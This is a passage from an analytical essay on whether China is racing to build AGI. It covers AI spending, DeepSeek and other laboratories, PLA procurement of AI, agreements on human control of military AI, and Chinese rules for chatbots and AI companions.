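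Elsewhere the link to central intent is weaker. In December 2023 Inner Mongolia held a competition for applications of general AI in Ulanqab, a city with a large cluster of data centres. More than 120 companies took part, and the organisers also launched a centre for integrating general AI with industry. Days later Anhui hosted a similar event for more than 300 teams and offered subsidies to winners who set up in the province. Provinces would hold such events if Beijing wanted AGI, but also if Beijing wanted AI widely adopted, or if local officials wanted investment and had picked up the terms then in favour. The competitions are therefore weak evidence for any one account of Beijing's aims over another.

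Shanghai's programme of April 2025 looks more serious, with separate research areas for embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence. Johnson emphasises that it appeared in the same month as Xi's study session. The city published its notice four days before the session, so it cannot have been responding to the summary, although officials may have known what was coming.

Local governments can also act against the centre's wishes. In the March 2026 forum, Schaefer describes how they rushed to build data centres to meet their targets, often without checking whether there was enough electricity or demand. The Five-Year Plan requires them to coordinate and build in an orderly way. An analyst who took the building boom as evidence of what Beijing wanted would have been wrong, because Beijing was about to restrain it.

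In October 2025, Johnson expected more prescriptive targets for computing, model capability and the use of agents. The Five-Year Plan, which followed five months later, was an obvious place for them. It promotes agents and large computing clusters, but none of the specialists in the forum reports a target for model capability, and Triolo finds no single headline goal for chip performance or capacity.

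## Do China's spending, chips and laboratories fit a race?

*Examining China's AI Financing*, by the American research firm Rhodium Group, forecasts that Chinese companies will spend about $139 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, twice as much as in 2025. Rhodium expects investment in US data centres to reach about $800 billion in the same year, roughly six times as much. The gap suggests that China's government is not determined to win a lasting lead, unless Chinese companies are spending less because they cannot get enough chips or raise enough money.

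### Private and state money

Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gave both figures to a committee of the US Congress in April in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026). The gap is real, but the figures are not directly comparable because they cover different numbers of companies and years.

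Alibaba's plan averages about $18 billion a year. The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion* (2026), whose title is in Singapore dollars, reports that by May the four American firms were planning to spend as much as $725 billion, or about $181 billion each. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, now intends to go well beyond the three-year budget, according to NDTV Profit's *Alibaba's Profit Dives 75% After Amping Up AI Spending*. The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth* reports that the company's capital expenditure (spending on lasting assets such as chips and buildings) rose 60 per cent to 50.5 billion yuan in the September quarter. Four quarters at that rate would come to about $30 billion, a sixth of the American average.

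ByteDance, which owns TikTok, may be spending more than twice that. In May it was discussing spending up to $70 billion in 2026, compared with about $25 billion in 2025, although the people who told reporters about the plan called the figures preliminary.

| Measure | Period | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure spending (Rhodium Group) | 2026, forecast | $139 billion | About $800 billion |
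| Private investment in AI | 2025 | $12.4 billion | $285.9 billion |
| Large cloud firms' capital expenditure as a share of all sales | Second quarter of 2026 | 25% | 33% |
| The same expenditure as a share of cloud revenue | Four quarters to mid-2026 | 111% | 119% |
| Growth in that expenditure | Four quarters to mid-2026 | 30% | 76% |

The private investment figures come from *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026). They show the widest gap, but the Chinese total excludes DeepSeek, which took no outside money until 2026.

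The last three rows are estimates by the investment bank Jefferies, reported in *中国云厂商资本开支转向智能算力* (2026) on the Chinese finance site JRJ. Jefferies compared Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu with the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Relative to their cloud revenue, the Chinese firms spent almost as much as the Americans over the year, so most of the gap in dollars reflects the size of the companies. This makes it hard to believe that Chinese companies are not trying. But Jefferies also points out that Tencent and Alibaba can earn the money back through better-targeted advertising and shopping recommendations. A company can spend heavily on AI for those purposes without any interest in AGI.

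Dollar figures also exaggerate the gap somewhat, because data centres cost much less to build in China. But Chinese chips are slower and use more electricity, which cancels some of the saving.

State money is harder to add up, because the funds run for different periods and cover different technologies. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of China's industrial policy for AI, describes an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups, vouchers for subsidised computing, state-backed laboratories and a national network that pools computing power from public and private data centres. The third round of the state's chip fund is worth $47 billion, more than five times as much as the AI fund. A separate $138 billion venture capital fund covers many technologies, and Chan names robotics as a key target. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised a trillion yuan over five years, about $28 billion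 a year, but spread it across chips, robots, low-flying aircraft, biomanufacturing and new materials.

RAND credits private firms with most of the growth in Chinese AI, and the state with making a strong industry more competitive. Rhodium Group expects that even a more aggressive state programme would favour chips over frontier laboratories.

### The distance from American models

DeepSeek released its V4 models in April 2026. A US government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the larger one, V4-Pro, and concluded in May that it performed roughly as well as the best American models of about eight months earlier. CAISI used nine benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), two of which were not public. Private tests matter because a developer can train a model, deliberately or not, on problems already online. Tech Times' *China's State AI Fund Backs DeepSeek in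 Up-to-$4 Billion Round* (2026) contrasts the gap of about eight months that CAISI found with the two to three months that DeepSeek reported.

CAISI works for one side of the competition, but DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has been more pessimistic in private. Speaking to investors in May 2026, he put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the United States, with a twentieth of the computing power, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a selection of quotations from a transcript that leaked in July. The technology site Huxiu published the transcript with a warning that software had transcribed the recording, that names and numbers might be wrong and that DeepSeek had not confirmed it. In *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, 李 and 温 (2026), two reporters for a Chinese business newspaper, wrote that one of the investing institutions had told them the contents were genuine.

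The two estimates may measure different things. CAISI compared test scores, while Liang may have meant the time DeepSeek would need to build what American laboratories already have. He said that the largest models now use about 800 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for each piece of text they process, while Chinese models use tens of billions. V4-Pro uses 49 billion, which fits his figure for Chinese models, but leading American laboratories do not publish this number for their own.

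On either estimate, the gap in performance is smaller than the gap in computing power. Chan's explanations include more efficient models, smuggled chips, computing rented abroad and training on American models' answers. A country that can stay eight months behind at a sixth of the cost may find second place tolerable, at least if its leader does not expect AI systems to start improving themselves.

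### The Believer and the Skeptic

In early 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, published an anonymous essay written as a debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic, who doubts it.

They start with policymakers. Much of their evidence is the same plans and Politburo summaries that Johnson and his critics dispute, but the Skeptic looks at what officials did afterwards. A couple of months after the Politburo's sentence on *tongyong* AI in 2023, the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, explained the term as systems that can do many tasks and said they were at an early stage. The industry ministry then made it one theme of a funding round, next to humanoid robots and the metaverse, and the projects were to build data centres with just 1,024 chips. The Believer replies that Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in February 2025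 that the world was moving from "weak AI to strong AI" and that AI was a commanding height in great-power competition. Gao's article is good evidence of the advice that reaches the leadership, but the funding round is better evidence of what officials thought the leadership wanted, and 1,024 chips is very few for a project meant to reach AGI.

The Believer has a stronger case on the laboratories. The founders or chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu (now Z.AI), Moonshot and MiniMax had all spoken of AGI as a goal. The Skeptic could point to Robin Li of Baidu, who thought AGI was far off, and to 01.AI, a start-up that had retreated from building its own base models.

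Some of the Skeptic's best evidence in the debate came from investment. Apart from DeepSeek, whose value was unknown, no major Chinese start-up was worth more than $3.3 billion, while OpenAI was worth $300 billion. This part of the essay is now out of date. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that DeepSeek raised about $7.4 billion in June 2026 at a valuation above $50 billion, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that it raised nearly $16 billion more in October. American valuations have grown too, with OpenAI and Anthropic each approaching a trillion dollars by June, but it is no longer true that Chinese investors won't make large bets on AGI.

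On computing power, their last topic, the Believer says that China would build clusters of 100,000 chips if it had enough chips. The Skeptic answers that by some estimates China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but scattered them across small sites that often stood idle. He thinks the real shortage was of people who believed in AGI enough to gather the chips in one place.

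ChinaTalk concludes that the Skeptic won the debate, especially on government policy, but warns that the evidence reflected only one point in time. Since then, the Skeptic's argument about the government has held up better than his argument about investors.

### Is there one national project?

China has something like a Manhattan Project for chips, a comparison Chan uses for the drive to build a supply chain that does not depend on the United States. Huawei coordinates a network of chip factories and toolmakers, and the latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through foreign controls.

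The use of finished chips is far less centralised. Liang told investors that too many Chinese companies were building base models, that this scattered resources and wasted some, and that three or four companies would be enough. He expects the market, and apparently not the government, to reduce their number as profits fall.

*The DeepSeek Thesis*, ChinaTalk's analysis of the leaked transcript, reports that Huawei set aside 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips for DeepSeek, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies. Chan reports that Huawei planned to make 750,000 chips of the main model in this series in 2026, so DeepSeek's share is about 2 per cent. If the government were building a national AGI project around DeepSeek, China's most famous AI laboratory, it would presumably have secured more chips for it. The government could have chosen another laboratory, but no other has received an obviously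 dominant share either.

The national computing network, which can look like a central project, connects data centres so that customers in one region can use spare capacity in another. This suits many small jobs. Training a frontier model, however, requires tens of thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, which chips in distant cities do badly. RAND also describes the allocation of AI chips among Chinese companies as inefficient.

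A real national project would be hard to hide completely. Companies might have to hand over chips or researchers to a single laboratory. That laboratory might stop publishing papers and releasing its models, and a very large data centre might go up with no obvious customers. Analysts could also compare the number of chips Huawei and its competitor Cambricon make with the number companies say they have bought. A large and growing gap would suggest that the state was collecting chips, although the armed forces could also be buying them.

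### Chan's several races

Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve a wide range of industries and services and are not aiming at AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers compete mainly in efficiency, adoption and physical uses, partly because they lack computing power and partly because of government policy.

Efficiency means getting more from fewer chips. Many Chinese models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters on each piece of text. Developers also save memory by storing the parameters as less precise numbers, a technique called quantisation. This can halve the memory that Alibaba's Qwen models use.

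Chinese companies rely on open models, which anyone can download and adapt, to gain users. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and Airbnb uses Qwen for much of its customer service. Open models bring in less money directly. According to Rhodium figures reported by Stan, all of China's AI models earn about $10.7 billion a year, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic report combined.

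China's clearest advantage is in physical uses of AI. It can make robots, cars and drones cheaply because it already makes the batteries, motors and sensors. The robot maker Unitree says it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Chinese robotaxi companies are expanding abroad.

Chan's account fits the state's spending well, and the AI+ targets for smart devices also support it. But efficiency is not really a separate race. In 李 and 温's version, Liang told investors that the more efficient each calculation becomes, the larger the model he can train with the same chips. For DeepSeek, efficiency is a way to reach the frontier with poor equipment. Adoption and physical uses are better examples of different goals, since a country could lead in robotaxis for years while buying or copying its best language models from someone else.

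### Laboratories that want AGI

Liang's transcript is the most detailed statement of frontier ambition by the head of a Chinese laboratory. He said that DeepSeek works only on the main path to AGI and treats its products as by-products. The path starts with models that reason step by step, followed by agents, models that keep learning after training, models that develop their own successors, and finally robots that do housework. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* carries a Reuters summary of the same priorities.

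The way Liang describes this work sounds less like a race. He called restraint the company's core strategy and said it makes AGI more likely in the long run. His researchers rarely work overtime and spend about half their time on projects they choose. ChinaTalk wrote that he did not sound like a man racing against time, and noted that the dangers of AGI never came up in four hours. Liang expects Chinese companies to supply the world with large amounts of cheap AI, much as they did with other goods, while America keeps its technical lead for now.

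Alibaba's Eddie Wu has also called AGI his company's ultimate goal, for commercial reasons. He reckons that wages make up about half of the world economy, so a system that could do most human work would create the largest industry of all. This motive does not depend on China reaching AGI before the United States.

Z.AI has gone furthest towards systems that improve themselves, one of the most dangerous goals in the field. In July 2026 its co-founder Tang Jie told employees that the company would devote the next two years to this goal in a "Touch High Project", according to a Wall Street Journal article in Mint (2026). He also promised what he called "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for research into how AI systems reach their decisions. An announcement to staff is weak evidence that Z.AI will keep either promise, and a Chinese start-up would struggle to raise billions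 of dollars for safety research.

### Wuhan and the other route to AGI

These laboratories mostly train large language models, as their American competitors do. *Wuhan's AI Development*, a CSET study (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), argues that state-funded Chinese institutes are also trying to develop AGI through embodiment, in which an AI system learns by acting in a real environment or a close simulation of one.

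Two groups work side by side in a technology zone in Wuhan, a city in central China. The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, with Huawei, announced a "general artificial intelligence platform" there in 2021 and runs a large model called Zidong Taichu in the city's AI computing centre. Peking University opened a second institute in 2022. Its chief scientist, Zhu Songchun, also founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Zhu's team built a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual city with simulated residents, to help officials predict the effects of policies and monitor people's movements. The National Natural Science Foundation, the main state funder of basic research, has included similar simulations in its guide for research on artificial general intelligence.

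If Hannas and colleagues are right, this kind of AGI would need less data and fewer chips, so spending on chips is a poor measure of Chinese ambition. This is their most important point, and a fair reason not to judge every programme by OpenAI's standards.

Their evidence for a race is weaker. They call AGI a national goal and write that DeepSeek's success confirms that China and the United States are racing to build it, but one company's success doesn't show what the government is trying to achieve. Much of what they describe in Wuhan could equally be meant to spread AI through local industry and give officials better surveillance tools. The AI computing centre there was serving about 300 companies by September 2024.

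The scale is also modest. The centre's capacity was 400 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second). If the figure refers to the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, this equals about 400 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Liang put DeepSeek's stock at the equivalent of about 20,000 such chips. Wuhan as a whole expected to have 30 exaflops in 2025, or very roughly 30,000 H100s, which Hannas and colleagues call the highest concentration in any Chinese city. Liang thought training a model as large as the biggest would take 50,000 of Nvidia's much more powerful GB300 chips. The Wuhan institutes may be doing serious research on AGI, but the state has not yet funded that research as if national survival depended on it.

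### Shortage or lack of interest?

Liang said that computing power limits the size of his models, and that he is nowhere near the point where making them larger stops improving them. He sets their size by what he can afford. He said that even if DeepSeek spent the whole 50 billion yuan it was raising, it could not train a model as large as the biggest ones. The wider pattern of spending supports his account, although he had good reason to blame his equipment when talking to investors, because his company is behind.

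Tencent spent less in 2025 because it had trouble getting chips, according to Rhodium Group. In 2026, as domestic production rose and access to Nvidia's H200 chips seemed to be getting easier, the forecast for Chinese AI spending doubled, which suggests that companies had been short of chips rather than interest. Money is tight as well. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had 170 billion yuan left over in 2025 after paying for their operations and investments, but in the first half of 2026 they ran 16 billion yuan short. Revenue from Chinese AI laboratories covers less than 8 per cent of this year's infrastructure spending. Stan reports that Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium study, told the New York Times that financing would probably matter more than chips in the long run.

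The chip shortage explains much of the gap for companies. It explains the state's choices less well, because a government short of chips can still decide who gets the ones it has. Beijing has not gathered them in one laboratory, and it has put far more money into making chips than into training models. It even discouraged companies from buying Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to sell.

The amount China spends on chips does not show whether Beijing wants AGI. A government that wanted to lead in frontier AI ten years from now might well build chip factories first, since laboratories that depend on American chips can never be secure. But as ChinaTalk's Skeptic points out, ordinary economic or military reasons would also justify the spending.

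Several developments could help to separate shortage from preference:

- **More domestic chips.** Chan cites plans to raise production of advanced chips from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers a year (a wafer is the silicon disc from which a factory cuts chips). If most of the new supply went to one or two laboratories for training, the shortage had been hiding an ambition to reach the frontier. If it went to factories, phones and ordinary cloud customers, Beijing cares more about diffusion.
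- **Less private money.** China's STAR 50 index of technology shares fell 43 per cent between late July and November 2026. If investors withdraw, officials will have to decide whether to rescue the frontier laboratories or let them merge and shrink.
- **Easier access to foreign chips.** A state that put the frontier first would let its best laboratories buy whatever they could get, even if this hurt domestic chipmakers.

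None of these would show whether China would stop if the United States did.

### Company aims and state aims

DeepSeek is now the hardest company to separate from the state. In June 2026 the state's AI fund invested in it directly and kept its voting rights, while other investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang controls, without voting rights. Liang had already told investors that AGI came before profit, so officials knew they were funding a company with that priority. More state institutions joined the October round.

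But Liang had the goal of AGI before the state fund invested. His hedge fund financed DeepSeek for years, and he opened its first funding round after rivals began hiring away his researchers and he wanted to offer employees shares. In ChinaTalk's assessment, he accepts the role of national champion and sees value in helping Beijing become independent of foreign chips, but doesn't want DeepSeek to become an arm of the state. The state fund's purchase shows that officials are content to support a laboratory that seeks AGI. They may also value DeepSeek as a source of cheap open models that run on Huawei's chips, which would benefit China even if AGI never arrives.

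The evidence is weaker for the others. State-led funds invested in Z.AI in March 2025, more than a year before Tang announced his project, and there is no sign that officials asked for the project. Wu's plans for Alibaba have a commercial explanation.

In one case in 2026, officials did ask for a frontier capability. After Anthropic released Mythos, a system that finds security flaws automatically, Beijing was alarmed and pushed Chinese companies to match it. In August, Z.AI said it had done so. Either type of racer might have reacted this urgently, but a follower would not have.

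## Is the Chinese military racing for an advantage in AI?

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, answers to the Communist Party, not the government. Its leaders expect AI to change how wars are fought, and the PLA has asked suppliers for thousands of AI systems, many meant to offset American strengths. But most publicly visible purchases are small, and public records rarely show which systems troops ended up using.

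### Intelligentised warfare

Chinese strategists describe military modernisation as a move from mechanisation (tanks, ships and aircraft) to informatisation (the networks and data that connect them) and then to intelligentisation (the use of AI and other new technologies). Intelligentised warfare, or *zhinenghua zhanzheng*, is war fought with these new technologies. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a CSET study (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), finds that the PLA is still working on informatisation and intelligentisation at the same time.

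The doctrine treats an enemy force as a system that can fail as a whole. Sensors collect data from the sea, the air and space. Software combines the data and picks out the radars, command posts and communication links that the rest of the force depends on. Missiles or cyberattacks disable those first. An army that can do this faster than its enemy can react might win without destroying most of the enemy's weapons.

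AI entered the official texts gradually. The 2015 defence white paper was about winning "informationized local wars" and mentioned smart weapons only in a list of trends. In October 2017, three months after the State Council's AI plan, Xi told the Party congress to speed up military intelligentisation. The 2019 white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon" and said that the PLA lagged far behind the world's leading militaries.

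The Party wants the PLA to be largely modern by 2035 and "world-class" by the middle of the century. In 2020 it added a goal for 2027, the army's centenary. It has not published an AI target for any of these dates. *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), the annual report to Congress by the US Department of War (formerly Defense), divides the 2027 goal by opponent. The PLA should be capable of "strategic decisive victory" over Taiwan, "strategic counterbalance" against the United States, and "strategic deterrence and control" against other countries in the region. Counterbalance sounds closer to parity than to a lasting lead, though the department also believes that China wants to replace the United States as the world's most powerful nation.

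### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is the policy of drawing civilian technology, companies and universities into defence, partly by making it easier for them to compete for military contracts. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces its origins to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007, and Xi made it a pillar of his defence policy. Officials now use the term less in public, for unclear reasons, but the Party announced further such reforms in July 2024.

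The PLA advertises for suppliers online, which suggests that China's AI companies and its army are not yet as integrated as the name "military-civil fusion" implies. The US Department of War itself describes a Chinese defence sector dominated by state-owned companies that face little competition and have little reason to cut costs.

The army can also use civilian AI without any fusion policy. Private firms have won most of the contracts to build tools on DeepSeek's models for the PLA, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. Because the models are open, the contractors did not need DeepSeek's help. Baptista (2026) reports in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* that researchers have even used models from OpenAI and Anthropic for defence work.

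### What the army buys

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations. The table covers the 338 organisations that won two or more, and counts only contracts with a published value.

| Type of supplier | Total value | Share of value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | $242.9 million | 63% | $747,340 |
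| Companies that report no state ownership | $100.8 million | 26% | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | $43.4 million | 11% | $161,438 |

State-owned arms companies still receive most of the money. China Electronics Technology Group, which makes radars and command systems, won 90 contracts. But 243 of the 338 suppliers reported no state ownership, although many of them probably have informal or hidden links to the state. The most successful of the 243, the speech-recognition company iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for a translation system and one for decision-support software.

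The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92 contracts, worth only $19.8 million in total. Its Institute of Automation won five of them. Hannas and colleagues linked the institute's work in Wuhan to AGI. One of the five contracts was for algorithms that recognise magnetic anomalies, which can reveal a submarine. This is useful military research, but it does not look like a secret AGI programme.

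The number of contracts rose by a fifth between May to December 2023 and the same months of 2024, and their value rose by 12.5 per cent, which is steady growth rather than a crash programme. Over two years, all the contracts with published values came to $535.5 million, less than a thousandth of what the Department of War thinks China spent on defence.

Probasco and colleagues studied an earlier stage, when the PLA invites companies to bid. They used more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years and read a large subset closely. The PLA wanted software to track ships and submarines, predict unrest from news and social media, make and detect deepfakes, and recognise people by the way they walk. One unit asked for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. Some requests specified American chips. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six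 months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting.

These records leave out secret contracts, and Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons. The PLA probably advertises publicly to reach companies that have never worked for it, so the contracts are likely to be small even if its total spending is large. CSET's findings are hard to check because the requests are no longer online and CSET does not cite individual documents.

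An earlier study, CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, found 343 AI contracts among more than 66,000 procurement records. CSET estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. CBS News was still citing that figure in December 2026, in *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. That amount would be only about half a per cent of China's military spending in 2024.

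There is some evidence that the PLA is using AI as well as buying it. According to a summary by the Syrian state news agency SANA, the November 2026 report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, described PLA exercises that year in which AI recognised targets, assigned them to weapons and helped commanders decide. An exercise shows that the army has a system to practise with, but not how well it would work in a war.

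### The Pentagon as a source

The Pentagon has an interest in how large the Chinese threat looks because it asks Congress for money to counter it. In December 2026, while Congress was debating a military spending package, President Trump wrote that China spends over $4 trillion on its military. The Pentagon's highest estimate for 2024 was $377 billion. CBS News also cites the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which put Chinese spending in 2025 at $336 billion and American spending at $954 billion.

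The Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington defence consultancy, estimates that China has spent more than the United States on military equipment since 2022, and puts the gap in 2024 at $6 billion. If this is right, total military spending understates how fast the PLA is buying new weapons. However, the comparison covers far more than AI.

The Department of War also had a reason to sound friendly when it published its report in December 2025, because Trump had agreed a trade truce with Xi and was planning a visit to Beijing. The preface says that the United States does not want to "strangle, dominate, or humiliate China". Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, complained in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that nobody could reconcile this with the military build-up described in the same document.

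DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025) quotes the report's passages on language models. Pentagon officials wrote that these models could help the PLA with cyber operations, military decisions and influence campaigns. They also wrote that military-civil fusion gives the PLA "an opportunity" to put private breakthroughs into its weapons, but this is not proof that it has done so.

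That same month the Pentagon launched a platform to give its staff commercial AI models. The Pentagon said adding Elon Musk's Grok would provide "a decisive information advantage". If a Chinese general had written this, people in Washington would probably cite it as evidence of a drive for superiority.

### A leap ahead or an answer to America?

PLA planners measure their forces against a "strong enemy", meaning the United States. McFaul and colleagues write that China's leaders believe military-civil fusion can help the PLA match and eventually surpass American capabilities. AI suits this ambition because American experience counts for less in a new field. The PLA might need decades to match the US Navy's skill with submarines, but it could perhaps skip a stage with cheap drones and better sensors. It is also ordering prototypes early, though they may well fail, rather than waiting for others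 to find out what works.

Much of the doctrine, however, came from observing the United States. In 2014 the Pentagon announced its Third Offset Strategy, a plan to keep ahead of China and Russia with autonomous systems and AI. In 2017 it began Project Maven, which uses AI to analyse drone footage. Chinese military writers followed both closely. In its 2019 white paper, China accused the United States of pursuing "absolute military superiority". China writes its white papers partly for foreign readers, so the accusation is weak evidence of what its officers believe.

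The requests to suppliers are better evidence, because the PLA wrote them to get things built. Probasco and colleagues find a persistent interest in detecting American ships and submarines and in countering American satellites. American forces are permanently based in Japan and South Korea, while Chinese forces rarely operate near the United States. China would therefore want many of these sensors even if it only wanted to defend its coast, but it would also want them to keep the US Navy away during an invasion of Taiwan. This is the security dilemma again, since the requests are consistent with either aim.

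Chinese military authors also doubt that AI will work as promised. CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles on AI and warfare, in which defence experts described technical problems that could keep the PLA from benefiting. According to SANA's summary of the commission's report, Chinese researchers say they lack varied, realistic data to train unmanned systems to recognise what they see. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little combat data of its own.

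The PLA's weakness in command, however, gives it a reason to want AI. Its press has long complained of "five incapables", officers who cannot judge a situation, understand orders from above, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Probasco and colleagues think this distrust of officers makes software for military decision-making especially attractive. The motive is to repair a weakness rather than to dominate, and the PLA would have it even if the United States had no military AI.

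Taiwan complicates the choice between the two accounts. Beijing would want the means to win a war over the island whatever American AI companies did, so some of its military AI is probably unconditional in the first sense. But that goal requires only a regional advantage, which drones, sensors and targeting software can provide without the world's best language model. An American pause in training frontier models would not affect most of this work in either country.

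CSET's work has a policy purpose too. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* drew on the same PLA documents days before a congressional committee discussed tighter export controls in April 2026. The PLA's demand for American chips is a fair argument for controls, but it does not show that the army wants those chips for a race to AGI.

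### Human control of weapons

China's record on mutual limits is a more direct test of whether it would accept restraint. That record is mixed, as is the United States' record. None of the commitments in the table is legally binding.

| Date and place | Commitment | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023, The Hague | General call for responsible military AI | Endorsed | Endorsed |
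| September 2024, Seoul | More detailed "Blueprint for Action" | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| November 2024, Lima | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Affirmed by Xi | Affirmed by Biden |
| February 2026, A Coruña | Declaration on responsible military AI | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Human involvement in military decisions | Not in the Chinese readout | Reported by the treasury secretary |

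The Lima statement is the clearest restraint that China has accepted, and both governments included it in their accounts of the meeting. It probably required China to give up little, because the Party leadership reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for itself and has no obvious wish to give it to a machine. The statement also leaves both countries free to use AI for early warning or to advise the leaders who make that decision.

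In United Nations talks, China has supported a ban on some autonomous weapons but defined them very narrowly, listing features in a 2022 paper such as killing indiscriminately and being impossible to switch off. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict very little. In 2021 China also called on all countries not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI. A conditional racer might make that call, but so might a country that was behind and wanted the leader to stop.

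The Shenzhen agreement is much less certain than some headlines suggest. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described it on television the day after Trump met Xi on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that people "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He then spoke only of "major" operations, a much weaker rule. He also presented the agreement as one of the trip's main achievements, so he had a reason to make it sound firm.

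The Chinese account is vaguer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), citing Xinhua, reports that Xi wanted the two countries to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The article does not connect this to weapons or military decisions. Reuters' summary of the Xinhua text, in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026), has the same general wording. Xi had already used almost the same words at the White House in September, according to NDTV Profit's *'Always Under Human Control'*.

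VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Xi may have agreed in private to more than Beijing published, or Bessent may have presented a general remark as a military promise. Until either government releases a text, the agreement is an American official's account of a conversation, not a Chinese commitment.

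Even a written promise would need to define human involvement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would check it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets is involved in a decision that mostly depends on the software's output.

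## What has Beijing put ahead of speed, and how did it answer calls to slow down?

Since 2020, China has held up its own companies' products, punished its largest technology firms and turned away foreign chips that those firms wanted. A government that put speed above everything else would not have done these things. In September 2026, China also had to respond when the heads of American laboratories called for slower development. Its response bears on whether China would race regardless of what its rivals did, which is the other sense of "unconditional".

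### Rules for chatbots and AI companions

Since 2023 China has made companies responsible for what their chatbots write. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, the interim measures on generative AI require providers and users to "adhere to core socialist values" and to prevent content that incites subversion of state power or damages the country's image. A company whose public chatbot could influence opinion has to pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the cyberspace regulator.

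This takes time and engineering work. Baidu unveiled Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, after the regulator approved it. Baidu probably used some of those five months to improve the product, so the regulator did not cause all of the delay.

A technical standard of February 2024 set out how developers should test their models. They had to write at least 500 questions that a model should refuse to answer, and the model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of them. They also had to write 500 questions that it should answer, and it could refuse no more than 5 per cent of those. The second requirement suggests that officials did not want chatbots that refused so many questions that nobody would use them.

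Beijing accepted somewhat slower releases here for the sake of political control. The measures slowed research much less, because they don't apply to models that a company develops without offering them to the public in China. A laboratory can train the largest model it can afford, and has to satisfy the censors only when it wants to offer the model to the public.

The regulator also relaxed requirements that mattered less to the Party. Its April 2023 draft would have required chatbots' answers to be true and accurate, which no language model could guarantee. In the final version, published three months later, the regulator kept the political duties but asked companies only to take effective steps to improve accuracy.

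Rules on AI services that imitate human personalities, such as virtual friends and partners, took effect on 15 July 2026. In a December 2025 draft, the cyberspace regulator told providers to watch for emotional dependence, remind users to take a break after two hours, and have a human take over if a user threatened suicide. Shortly before the rules took effect, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable humanlike agents designed by users. The rules were mainly meant to protect social stability and children, and the companies lost a popular feature. But a ban on custom companions does little to slow the training of a frontier model, so these rules are weaker evidence than the 2023 measures that Beijing puts other goals ahead of speed.

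### The technology crackdown

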